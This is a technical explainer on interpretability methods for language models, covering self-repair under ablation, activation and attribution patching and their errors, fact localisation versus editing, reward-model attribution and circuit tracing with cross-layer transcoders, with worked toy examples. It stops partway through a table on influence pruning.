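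They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect on the leading token's logit and the total effect of resample ablation. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer should also damage whatever depends on it. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, they ablated an attention layer, and a later attention layer increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of what the ablation removed, close to the 3 out of 4 that D restores in the toy network.

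Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect for single heads on ordinary text, but it was much less consistent. In their example, a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later parts of the model overcorrected, and removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

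Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the normalisation step before the logits, which involves no backup part. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to enlarge the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

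It is puzzling that a model can compensate for damage that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would reward robustness, but they call this conjecture. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) offers another possible explanation. The study compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in normal runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and the reversal grew with the strength of the earlier contribution. Removing a layer from such a model also removes the next layer's reversal of it, so the total effect is smaller than the direct effect even if no part serves as a backup. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found no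 such pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first found backup heads.

### When activity and effect disagree

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compared attention with patching in a small transformer that solves a problem in number theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. The model received 128 numbers for each curve, one for each whole number from 1 to 128, and predicted whether the rank was 0 or 1. The number at each prime position comes from counting the curve's solutions modulo that prime, and these numbers determine all the others. The model was correct about 99% of the time.

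Konda copied the model's state at one position from a rank-0 run into a rank-1 run and measured how much of the difference in logits this restored, averaging over 200 pairs of curves.

| Position | Attention weight in one first-layer head | Share of the difference restored |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 47 | below 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |

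Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all the model's layers, but position 31 had the largest effect, and position 11 was not in the top ten by effect. Primes dominate both rankings, so attention indicated the right kind of position, but it was a poor guide to which primes mattered.

The patching numbers also need some caution, because they are all small and those for 31 and 13 are nearly tied. Konda also found that the neuron that best separates the two ranks weights each prime *p* by roughly log(*p*)/*p*, which gives 11 about twice the weight of 31. These weights apply to the input values before Konda rescaled them to a common range. The original values tend to be larger at larger primes, but 11 still has slightly more weight than 31 after rescaling. So patching one position at a time may understate how much the model uses 11.

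Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, sampling 100 features from each layer. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its output vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens on this list. For the output score, they sharply increased the feature's activation on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the listed tokens rose, adjusted for rank.

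Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. A layer-8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up far enough made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a moderate setting, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

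Arad and colleagues then steered the models with different sets of features and counted how many of the listed tokens appeared in each short text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Some of this gain follows from the method, because the score and the count use the same tokens. AxBench, a separate benchmark that also rates fluency and instruction following, is a better test. There, selecting features by output score raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The paper's claim of a nearly threefold improvement comes from comparing its filtered results with lower scores from an earlier study. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

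Arad and colleagues' results show that a feature's activity is a poor guide to what turning it up will do. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing the features whose activity best correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to produce it. A feature with a low output score may still be useful to the model. Many features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that these have intermediate roles.

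### Unnatural internal states

An intervention can put a model into a state that no real input would produce. Even the toy network's direct effect depends on such a state, because B and D are never both 0 in a normal run. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zero ablation always has this problem.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swapping in real values can still put a model in an unnatural state. Suppose all of a model's natural states for some category lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. The researchers found such departures in practice with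 three common intervention methods.

Whether a departure from natural states matters depends on the claim. If it is in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, it doesn't undermine a claim about the output. A departure is dangerous when it switches on a route the model doesn't normally use, particularly if that route gives the result the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues propose training the intervention to stay close to natural states, which they present as a first step. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without making the intervention less accurate. They don't conclude that the existing methods are invalid.

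Makelov and colleagues had already constructed a case in which patching can mislead. Their network turns an input *x* into three units, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output always equals *x*. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second could affect it but is 0 for every input. In a run with *x* = 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). Patching in a value from a run with *x* = 3, but only along the diagonal direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the units to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This matches the output of the *x* = 3 run, even though the patch did not change the third unit, which normally carries the signal.

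They found the same thing in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes little to the name-choosing circuit. Patching the whole layer moved the logit difference 8% the wrong way. Patching one direction within it, found by optimising for an effect on the output, moved it 46.7% the right way. That effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, a change that should not affect a genuine signal. The same check on the direction in the residual stream lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

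Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad, since it also counts intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their toy network has a weakness of this kind, because describing its three units with rotated axes makes the "illusory" direction the genuine one. They argue that real models don't allow this, since the rotation would have to mix different components. Despite the dispute, their check is still a useful precaution, especially when someone has found a direction by searching for one that changes the output.

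### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where patching locates it. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activity a few layers at a time and see where the probability recovers.

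ROME changes a fact by altering the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. Where tracing located a fact had almost no bearing on where editing worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But because edits succeeded so often in nearly every tested layer, a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

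One possible explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that an edit can work by opening a normally unused route, whether or not the layer holds the fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives a more specific one. It found that edits by ROME and its successor MEMIT redirect attention so that the model no longer retrieves the old fact, which remains in place. Blocking a small set of weights, chosen using only a few edits, restored the original answers for other edited facts too.

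*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that causal tracing placed a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing agreed with two other ways of locating facts in both models, but its results matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly in one model (a correlation of 0.98) and only weakly in the other (0.33). Tracing can therefore correctly identify where a model recalls a fact without reliably predicting where an edit will work.

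### Necessary parts and working explanations

Even a complete list of necessary parts may not explain how a system works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, imagines a researcher who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammers. The researcher correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display video, but still doesn't know how the card does it.

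Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a similar experiment on a chip that engineers already understand. They used an exact simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor in an early Atari console and treated three video games as its behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked which games still ran. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. However, each transistor belongs to a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that any program can use, and a game fails if it needs that operation. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

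The same mistake is easy to make with a language model, because a head that one task needs may do a more general job. Wang and colleagues guarded against it by testing both what their heads compute and whether the task needs them. In their account, the model finds the right name by rejecting the one that occurs twice, so a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. When they added a sentence about Mary, the share of wrong names rose from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do with them.

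## Attribution: dividing the output among the parts

Attribution calculates each part's share of the output using numbers from one run or a few runs, while patching needs a separate run for every part. A part's share can differ from the amount the output would lose without that part.

### Direct logit attribution

Because the residual stream after the last layer is a sum, researchers can score each part's addition against the token's output vector separately, and the scores add up to the logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the rule for this "direct logit attribution":

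share of a part = (vector the part adds at the last position) · (output vector of the token)

Suppose a model keeps only two numbers at each position, and the output vectors are (2, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 2) for "Lyon".

| Part | Vector it adds | Share of "Paris" logit | Share of "Lyon" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention head | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 | 3 |
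| MLP layer | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Sum | (6, 4) | 16 | 14 | 2 |

Only the values in the last column affect which city is more likely. The MLP layer adds 4 to the logit for "Paris" but 5 to the logit for "Lyon", so it makes "Paris" less likely relative to "Lyon".

In a real model, the shares add up exactly only if researchers treat the final rescaling as fixed at its value in that run. A more serious limitation is that direct attribution leaves out a part's effects through later layers. In the name-choosing circuit from the previous section, the heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name would get little credit, although the circuit depends on them.

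In the toy network, *y* = 0.1A + 4B + D, with A = 10, B = 1 and D = max(0, 3 − 4B) = 0. Direct attribution gives A a share of 1, B a share of 4 and D a share of 0, which add up to the output of 5. Yet removing B lowers the output by only 1, the same as removing A, because D rises to 3 when B is removed.

### From slopes to attribution patching

Researchers use gradients to include effects that pass through later layers. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation measures how fast the output changes when that activation changes slightly and every later part of the network responds. A backward pass, which works from the output back through the network, computes the gradients for all activations at once. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives a simple attribution score called gradient times activation.

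This score is a special case of attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching without doing the patches. Let *M*(*a*) be the output when a part has activation *a*, and let *a*′ be the replacement value. Activation patching measures the effect *M*(*a*) − *M*(*a*′). A Taylor expansion writes the output after the patch in terms of the slope *M*′ and the curvature *M*″ at the original activation:

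*M*(*a*′) = *M*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*)*M*′(*a*) + ½(*a*′ − *a*)²*M*″(*a*) + …

Dropping every term after the slope and rearranging gives

effect ≈ (*a* − *a*′) × *M*′(*a*)

For a part with many numbers, such as the output of an attention head, researchers do this for each number and add up the results. If the replacement value is zero, the formula becomes gradient times activation, which therefore estimates the effect of zero ablation.

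Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* and calculated how much time it saves. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching needs one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which together take about as long as four runs, a 30,000-fold saving. The saving is larger for neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations that researchers could patch on a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

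Gradient-based shares add up within a layer but not across layers. An MLP layer's share is the sum of its neurons' shares. But if a head in layer 7 affects the output only through a head in layer 8, both heads get credit for the same effect, and adding their shares counts it twice. A list of shares from the whole model therefore doesn't divide the output into separate parts.

### The toy network under each rule

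At B = 1, the output has a slope of 4 with respect to B. Unit D is off, and a slight change in B doesn't switch it on. Attribution patching therefore predicts that setting B to 0 will lower the output by 1 × 4 = 4.

The real loss is 1, because the slope doesn't stay at 4. As B falls from 1 to 0.75, the output falls from 5 to 4. Below 0.75, D switches on and rises by as much as B's contribution falls, so the output stays at 4 down to B = 0.

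Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the slope over the whole route from the replacement value to the real one:

share = (*a* − *a*′) × (average slope between *a*′ and *a*)

For B, the slope is 4 over a quarter of the route and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1 and the share is 1 × 1 = 1.

| Unit | Activation | Direct attribution | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Loss when removed |
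|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's activation is the largest only because of its scale. The other four measures all give A a value of 1 because nothing else in the network responds to it.

The measures give different values for B because direct attribution measures B's direct effect, while the loss when B is removed measures its total effect. The total effect is smaller because D compensates when B is removed.

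D scores zero in every column, but it is the only reason the scores for B differ. A researcher who kept only the units with large scores would drop D and could not then explain why removing B has so little effect.

In a large model, integrated gradients loses the advantage it seems to have here over the other two methods, because averaging ten slopes for one part takes ten backward passes, while patching that part exactly takes a single run. Researchers therefore usually move many parts, or the entire input, along the route together and share the passes. The result is then no longer the exact effect of changing one part alone. As with patching, it also depends on the replacement value. Ferrando and colleagues also warn, citing a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, that integrated gradients and some other popular methods can be unreliable guides to how a model would behave if its input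 were different.

### Saturation and cancellation

A slope taken at one point can badly underestimate an effect, and Kramár and colleagues identified two common ways for this to happen.

Saturation occurs where a curve is flat at the starting point but steep further along. Attention weights are a common case, because they can't go above one. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the correct one has a score 6 higher than the other, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Each unit of attention weight on that position adds 3 to the correct token's logit. A patch lowers the score difference by 8, to −2, and the weight drops to 0.119. The logit falls by 0.878 × 3, or about 2.6. But at the starting point the weight changes by only 0.0025 per unit of score, so the slope gives an estimated fall of 8 × 0.0025 × 3 = 0.06, which is too small by a factor of about 45.

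*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small attention weight *α* becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/*α*). In the example, the neglected position has a weight of 0.0025, so its score would have to rise by about 6, the natural logarithm of 1/0.0025. A patch that moves the score by 1 or 2 would leave the weight nearly unchanged, and the slope would estimate the patch's effect well.

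Cancellation occurs when a part pushes the output up by one route and down by another. Suppose a neuron adds 3.0 to a logit directly and subtracts 2.5 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.5. If the slope gives the right value for the direct route but overestimates the indirect one by 20%, the estimates are 3.0 and −3.0. The neuron then seems to have no effect, so a 20% error in one route has caused a 100% error in the total.

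The toy network also shows cancellation if the calculation starts from B = 0. Raising B slightly from there adds 4 per unit directly and subtracts 4 per unit through D, so the slope is zero. Attribution patching therefore predicts that setting B to 1 has no effect, but the output rises from 4 to 5. The method estimates B's effect as 4 or 0, depending on which run supplies the slope, while the true effect is 1 in both directions.

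### Repairs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a repair for each problem. For saturation, they recalculate the attention weights exactly after the change and use slopes only from there on. In the example above, this gives the exact drop in weight, 0.878, and so the correct loss of 2.6. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the slopes that run through that layer, and average the sizes of the results. When the blocked layer carries the neuron's indirect effect, the estimate is 3.0 instead of 0, so the neuron stays in the ranking. They tested both repairs on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important parts with less compute than the other approaches they tried, and the repairs found some of those it had missed.

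Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the curvature term in the Taylor expansion. They found that this curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network and is nearly uncorrelated (0.04) with the shape of the part's own activation function. Correcting only for the part's own curvature made the estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected.

Their repair calculates the curvature of the whole network in the direction of the patch and adds the missing term. For large changes, they divide the patch into small steps and correct each one. In the toy network, the curvature at B = 1 is zero because D switches on at a sharp corner, so a single correction leaves the estimate at 4. Five steps use the slopes at 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and give an estimate of 1.6.

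Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most important parts, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
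| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction worked well for choosing names in most models but barely helped with facts. The prompts may partly explain the difference, since the researchers swapped names in one task and inserted a random word in the other. For each part, the correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact patch takes one forward pass, so exact patching may be simpler for a short list of suspect parts.

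Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) took this approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Because the errors for many parts tend to have the same sign on any one prompt, they patched a small sample of neurons exactly, took the median error and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They used the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

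They also learned each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect on new ones. This cut the error by 75 to 79% for recalling facts in two Qwen models. But it raised the error by 52% for choosing names in one of those models, probably because the heads and prompts they had measured weren't representative.

### Learning which parts to keep

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, replaced the fixed formula with a training procedure. Every part of the model has a score, which starts at zero. Each training step then works as follows:

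1. The program picks a random budget *k*, the number of parts to keep, and a pair of prompts with different answers.
2. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*. Each part outputs a mixture of its normal value and its value on the other prompt, with more of the normal value if its weight is high.
3. It runs the model on this mixture and adjusts the scores to favour the original answer.

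Because the budget changes at every step, the scores form a single ranking that works for circuits of all sizes. The best ten parts are always among the best hundred, so the circuits nest like the Russian dolls in the method's name. The procedure is closely related to the older methods. If training stops after one step, the scores are, on average, a version of integrated gradients.

The researchers tested the ranking on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four language models and tasks such as choosing a name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The test keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces the others with their values on the other prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference the circuit recovers. It repeats this for circuits from 0.1% to 100% of the model and averages the results. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, and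 the runner-up scored 1.95.

This is a large lead, but the score doesn't measure how closely a circuit reproduces the model. A circuit that matched the whole model's logit difference would score 1. A score of 5.6 means the chosen circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if they leave out parts that normally reduce the logit difference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the logit difference has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate the average.

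They therefore added a second measure, compactness, which measures only whether the right answer still ranks above the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. On compactness, their method did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of parts and slightly worse for others. A version trained with more small budgets beat integrated gradients on compactness but had a smaller lead on the main score.

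They also compared the rankings from different methods. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked MLP layers differently. Exact interventions on one part at a time gave rankings similar to those of Matryoshka attribution. This is reassuring, but the two methods measure different things. An intervention on one part shows what the model loses without it, while Matryoshka attribution is used to find a group of parts that can produce the answer together.

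### Opposite rankings in reward models

Direct attribution and patching gave strikingly different results with *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, released in April 2026. Reward models score the answers of other language models during training so that those models learn to give answers people prefer. A reward model outputs a single number, so direct attribution divides that number among the parts instead of a token's logit.

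The study covered two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, both built on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Each has 32 layers, or 64 parts if attention and MLP count separately. For a pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected, the study ranked all 64 parts by the size of their direct share, then by the effect of replacing each part's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one. The Spearman correlation between two such rankings is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

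| Quality that separates the answers | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The rankings by direct share and by patching effect were unrelated or weakly reversed. For helpfulness in Skywork, the MLPs in the last three layers had the largest direct shares, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points of reward, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53 points, and from the first attention layer, at 6.09.

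Direct attribution and removal can rank the same parts differently, and both rankings can be right. Suppose an early unit E has an activation of 1, a late unit L computes 5E, and the output is L. Direct attribution gives L a share of 5 and E a share of 0, because only L adds to the output directly. Removing either unit lowers the output by 5, because L has nothing to multiply without E. If the network also has a backup that computes 5E when L is missing, removing L changes nothing but removing E still lowers the output by 5, so the two rankings are reversed. The late MLPs in Skywork added much of the score directly, but other parts could apparently make up for losing them. The first layers add little to the score directly, though everything later depends on them.

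The evidence for the exact correlations in the table is weak, because the study patched only one pair of answers for each quality. The evidence for the attribution results is much stronger, since the last MLP was among the top ten parts for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category the study listed.

The patching results for the early layers also call for caution. Researchers normally patch between closely matched prompts, but the two answers in a pair are different texts. The 30.31-point effect is nearly five times the average helpfulness gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected answers, so swapping the first MLP's activity at every token probably scrambled the model's representation of the text as well as transferring what made one answer worse.

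The study also compared patching only with direct attribution. Unlike direct attribution, gradient methods such as attribution patching count effects that pass through later layers, so these results don't show that attribution patching would fail on the same models.

### When attribution is enough

Attribution patching often agrees well with exact activation patching. In GPT-2's name-choosing task, Zhang and Wang found that it identified 19 of the 20 heads that mattered most by activation patching. In the one clear failure they describe, it underestimated the effect of a head in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th instead of 7th.

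Even inaccurate estimates can be useful for finding a circuit. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between parts. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average. In the one connection they examined closely, the slope was steep at first and then flattened, like B's in the toy network. Yet attribution patching was better than the existing automated methods at finding known circuits. To find a circuit, researchers mainly need to rank the important connections near the top, so the exact sizes matter less.

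But the two methods can agree in one model and not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. Their rankings were almost identical in GR00T N1.7, with a Spearman correlation of 0.972, and nearly unrelated in π0.5, at 0.097. Researchers therefore have to check some of the estimates in each new model.

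Nanda found the approximation decent for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, but bad for large ones, such as replacing a whole residual stream. A model has few enough large parts that each can be patched exactly. Patching all 64 parts of Skywork took about half an hour per pair of answers, compared with ten seconds for direct attribution.

Direct attribution is enough, without an intervention, to support a claim about what each part wrote to the logits in a particular run. Gradient-based attribution is often the only practical way to start a search through millions of neurons. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the parts by attribution, then measuring their exact effects by patching, starting with the highest-ranked. This exposes parts that attribution overrated, but not those it underrated, because they stay far down the list. To look for these, the researchers patch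 random groups of the remaining parts and use the results to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

To show that the model would have answered differently without some part, researchers have to intervene on that part. To show that several parts work together, they have to intervene on all of them at once, because attribution patching estimates the effect of each part while the others keep their normal values. If one part can stand in for another, both may have small estimated effects even though removing both would change the answer.

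## How a pathway is traced in an attribution graph

Attribution patching gives each part a score, while an attribution graph also shows which parts affected which others. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for drawing such a graph for a single prompt. IBM was describing this research when it wrote of pathways that "light up".

MLP layers make an attribution graph hard to draw. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs, so its output isn't the sum of what each input would have produced separately, and there is no single correct way to attribute that output to individual inputs. The researchers therefore built a second version of the model in which, for a given prompt, one feature's effect on another is its activation multiplied by a fixed number.

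### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The new parts come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate all of a model's MLP layers together. An ordinary transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce that layer's MLP output. A cross-layer feature also reads at one layer, but it helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate output vector for each.

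If *x*ₗ is the residual stream that the MLP in layer *l* reads, the encoder computes the activations of that layer's features as

*a*ₗ = *f*(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

Here *E*ₗ holds the features' input weights, and *f* is the hard threshold described earlier. The decoder then adds up the contributions of all features so far. For the MLP in layer 3, the imitation is

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

where *D*₁₃ holds the output vectors with which features in layer 1 write to layer 3, and so on. Training minimises the loss

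loss = Σ |*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ|² + *λ* Σ tanh(*c* × |*d*| × *a*)

The first sum, over the layers, measures how far the imitation *ŷ*ₗ is from the true MLP output *y*ₗ. The second sum, over the features, is the penalty for activity described earlier, where |*d*| is the length of a feature's output vectors concatenated into one. The constants *λ* and *c* set how heavy the penalty is and how soon it levels off.

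A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, shortens the paths in an attribution graph. Models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers, and separate transcoders need a new feature for it at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is "Denmark", separate transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

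The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can omit steps that the model takes. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show these interactions.

Training also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

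### Rebuilding the model for one prompt

The researchers next replace every MLP's output with the transcoder's output and leave the attention heads in place. They call the result the replacement model. For their 18-layer research model, the replacement model picked the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Errors build up because a small error in one layer changes the input to the next.

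To match the original model more closely, researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation of it, at every layer and token position. They add these differences back as fixed vectors, which corrects every error. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to each position) and the normalisation divisors.

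The local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt because the researchers add back the transcoder's errors. The match therefore doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

Once the attention patterns and divisors are constants, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition.

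### What an edge means

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error vectors and the likeliest next tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions appears as two nodes. The weight of the edge from one node to another is

edge = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the source's activation and *w* is the amount that one unit of source activation adds to the target's input. To find *w*, the program adds up every route from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, leaving out routes that pass through another feature.

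Suppose a model represents each position with two numbers. At the word "Digital", a "Digital" feature has an activation of 3 and the output vector (2, 1). An attention head at the last position attends to that word with a weight of 0.5 and copies its vector unchanged. A "say D_" feature at the last position, which promotes an answer beginning with D, has the input weights (1, 2). Then *w* is 0.5 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) = 2, and the edge is 3 × 2 = 6.

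A feature's input before its threshold is applied is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) states this while extending the method to a model that also takes images. Suppose the "say D_" feature also receives 2 from an "in an acronym" feature and −2 from an error node. Its input is then 6 + 2 − 2 = 6. If its threshold is 5, the feature activates with a value of 6.

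An edge still doesn't give the effect of removing its source, because it is only the source's contribution to the input in this run, and the threshold determines how the activation responds when that input changes. Without "Digital", the input is 0 and the activation falls by 6, which equals the edge. Without the acronym feature, the input is 4, which is below the threshold, so the activation also falls by 6, three times the size of that edge.

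Edges can be compared only with other edges into the same target. If an engineer rescaled a feature by a factor of 20, as in the earlier example, every edge into it would shrink by that factor and every edge out of it would stay the same.

The sums are also exact only in the rebuilt model and on this prompt. On another prompt the heads attend elsewhere, so *w* changes for any edge that runs through attention. In the original model, changing a feature might also change where later heads attend, but the edges don't include this effect because the attention is frozen.

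Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold on every prompt. The part of *w* that runs straight through the residual stream doesn't depend on the prompt, so they could calculate it from the transcoder's weights alone. The results were mostly hard to interpret, because millions of features share one residual stream and two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that has no effect. The weights were easier to interpret when the researchers kept only features that are active on a narrow task, such as adding two numbers.

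### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers decide which nodes to keep by calculating each node's influence on the output along all paths.

The program first drops the minus signs from the edges. It then divides each edge by the total going into the same target, so that every target's incoming shares add up to one. This also removes the problem of scale. If *A* is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

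*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

*A* contains the direct connections, *A*² the two-step paths, *A*³ the three-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The series ends because edges only run forward through the model. *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In the example above, the "say D_" feature has incoming edges of 6, 2 and −2, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose a "say DAG" feature gets half its input from "say D_" and half directly from "Digital", and the output gets 60% of its input from "say DAG" and 40% from "say D_".

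| Node | Paths to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.72 |
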